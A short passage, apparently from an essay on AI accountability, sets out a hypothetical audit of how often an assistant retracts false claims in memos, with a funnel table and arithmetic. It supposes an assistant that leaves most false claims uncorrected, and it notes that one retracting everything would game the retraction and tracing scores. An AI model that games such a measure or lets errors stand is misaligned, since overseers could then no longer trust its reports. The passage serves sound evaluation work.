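A company could measure all of this for its own assistant. An auditor would draw a random sample of memos from six months earlier, check their claims against the sources, and follow each false one through the records. Suppose the auditor finds 200 false claims:

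| Step | Claims left |
|---|---|
| False claims in the sample | 200 |
| Someone disputed the claim | 50 |
| The assistant then retracted it | 40 |
| Every unsupported dependent claim also fell | 24 |
| Every known reader heard about it | 12 |

The assistant retracted 80% of the false claims that people disputed, but it completely retracted only 6% of all false claims. If the other rates stayed the same, perfect tracing of dependent claims would raise the number of complete retractions from 12 to 20, while having people dispute every false claim would raise it to 48. The auditor should also count the true claims the assistant withdrew, because an assistant that retracted everything would score perfectly on the second and third steps (retraction and tracing).
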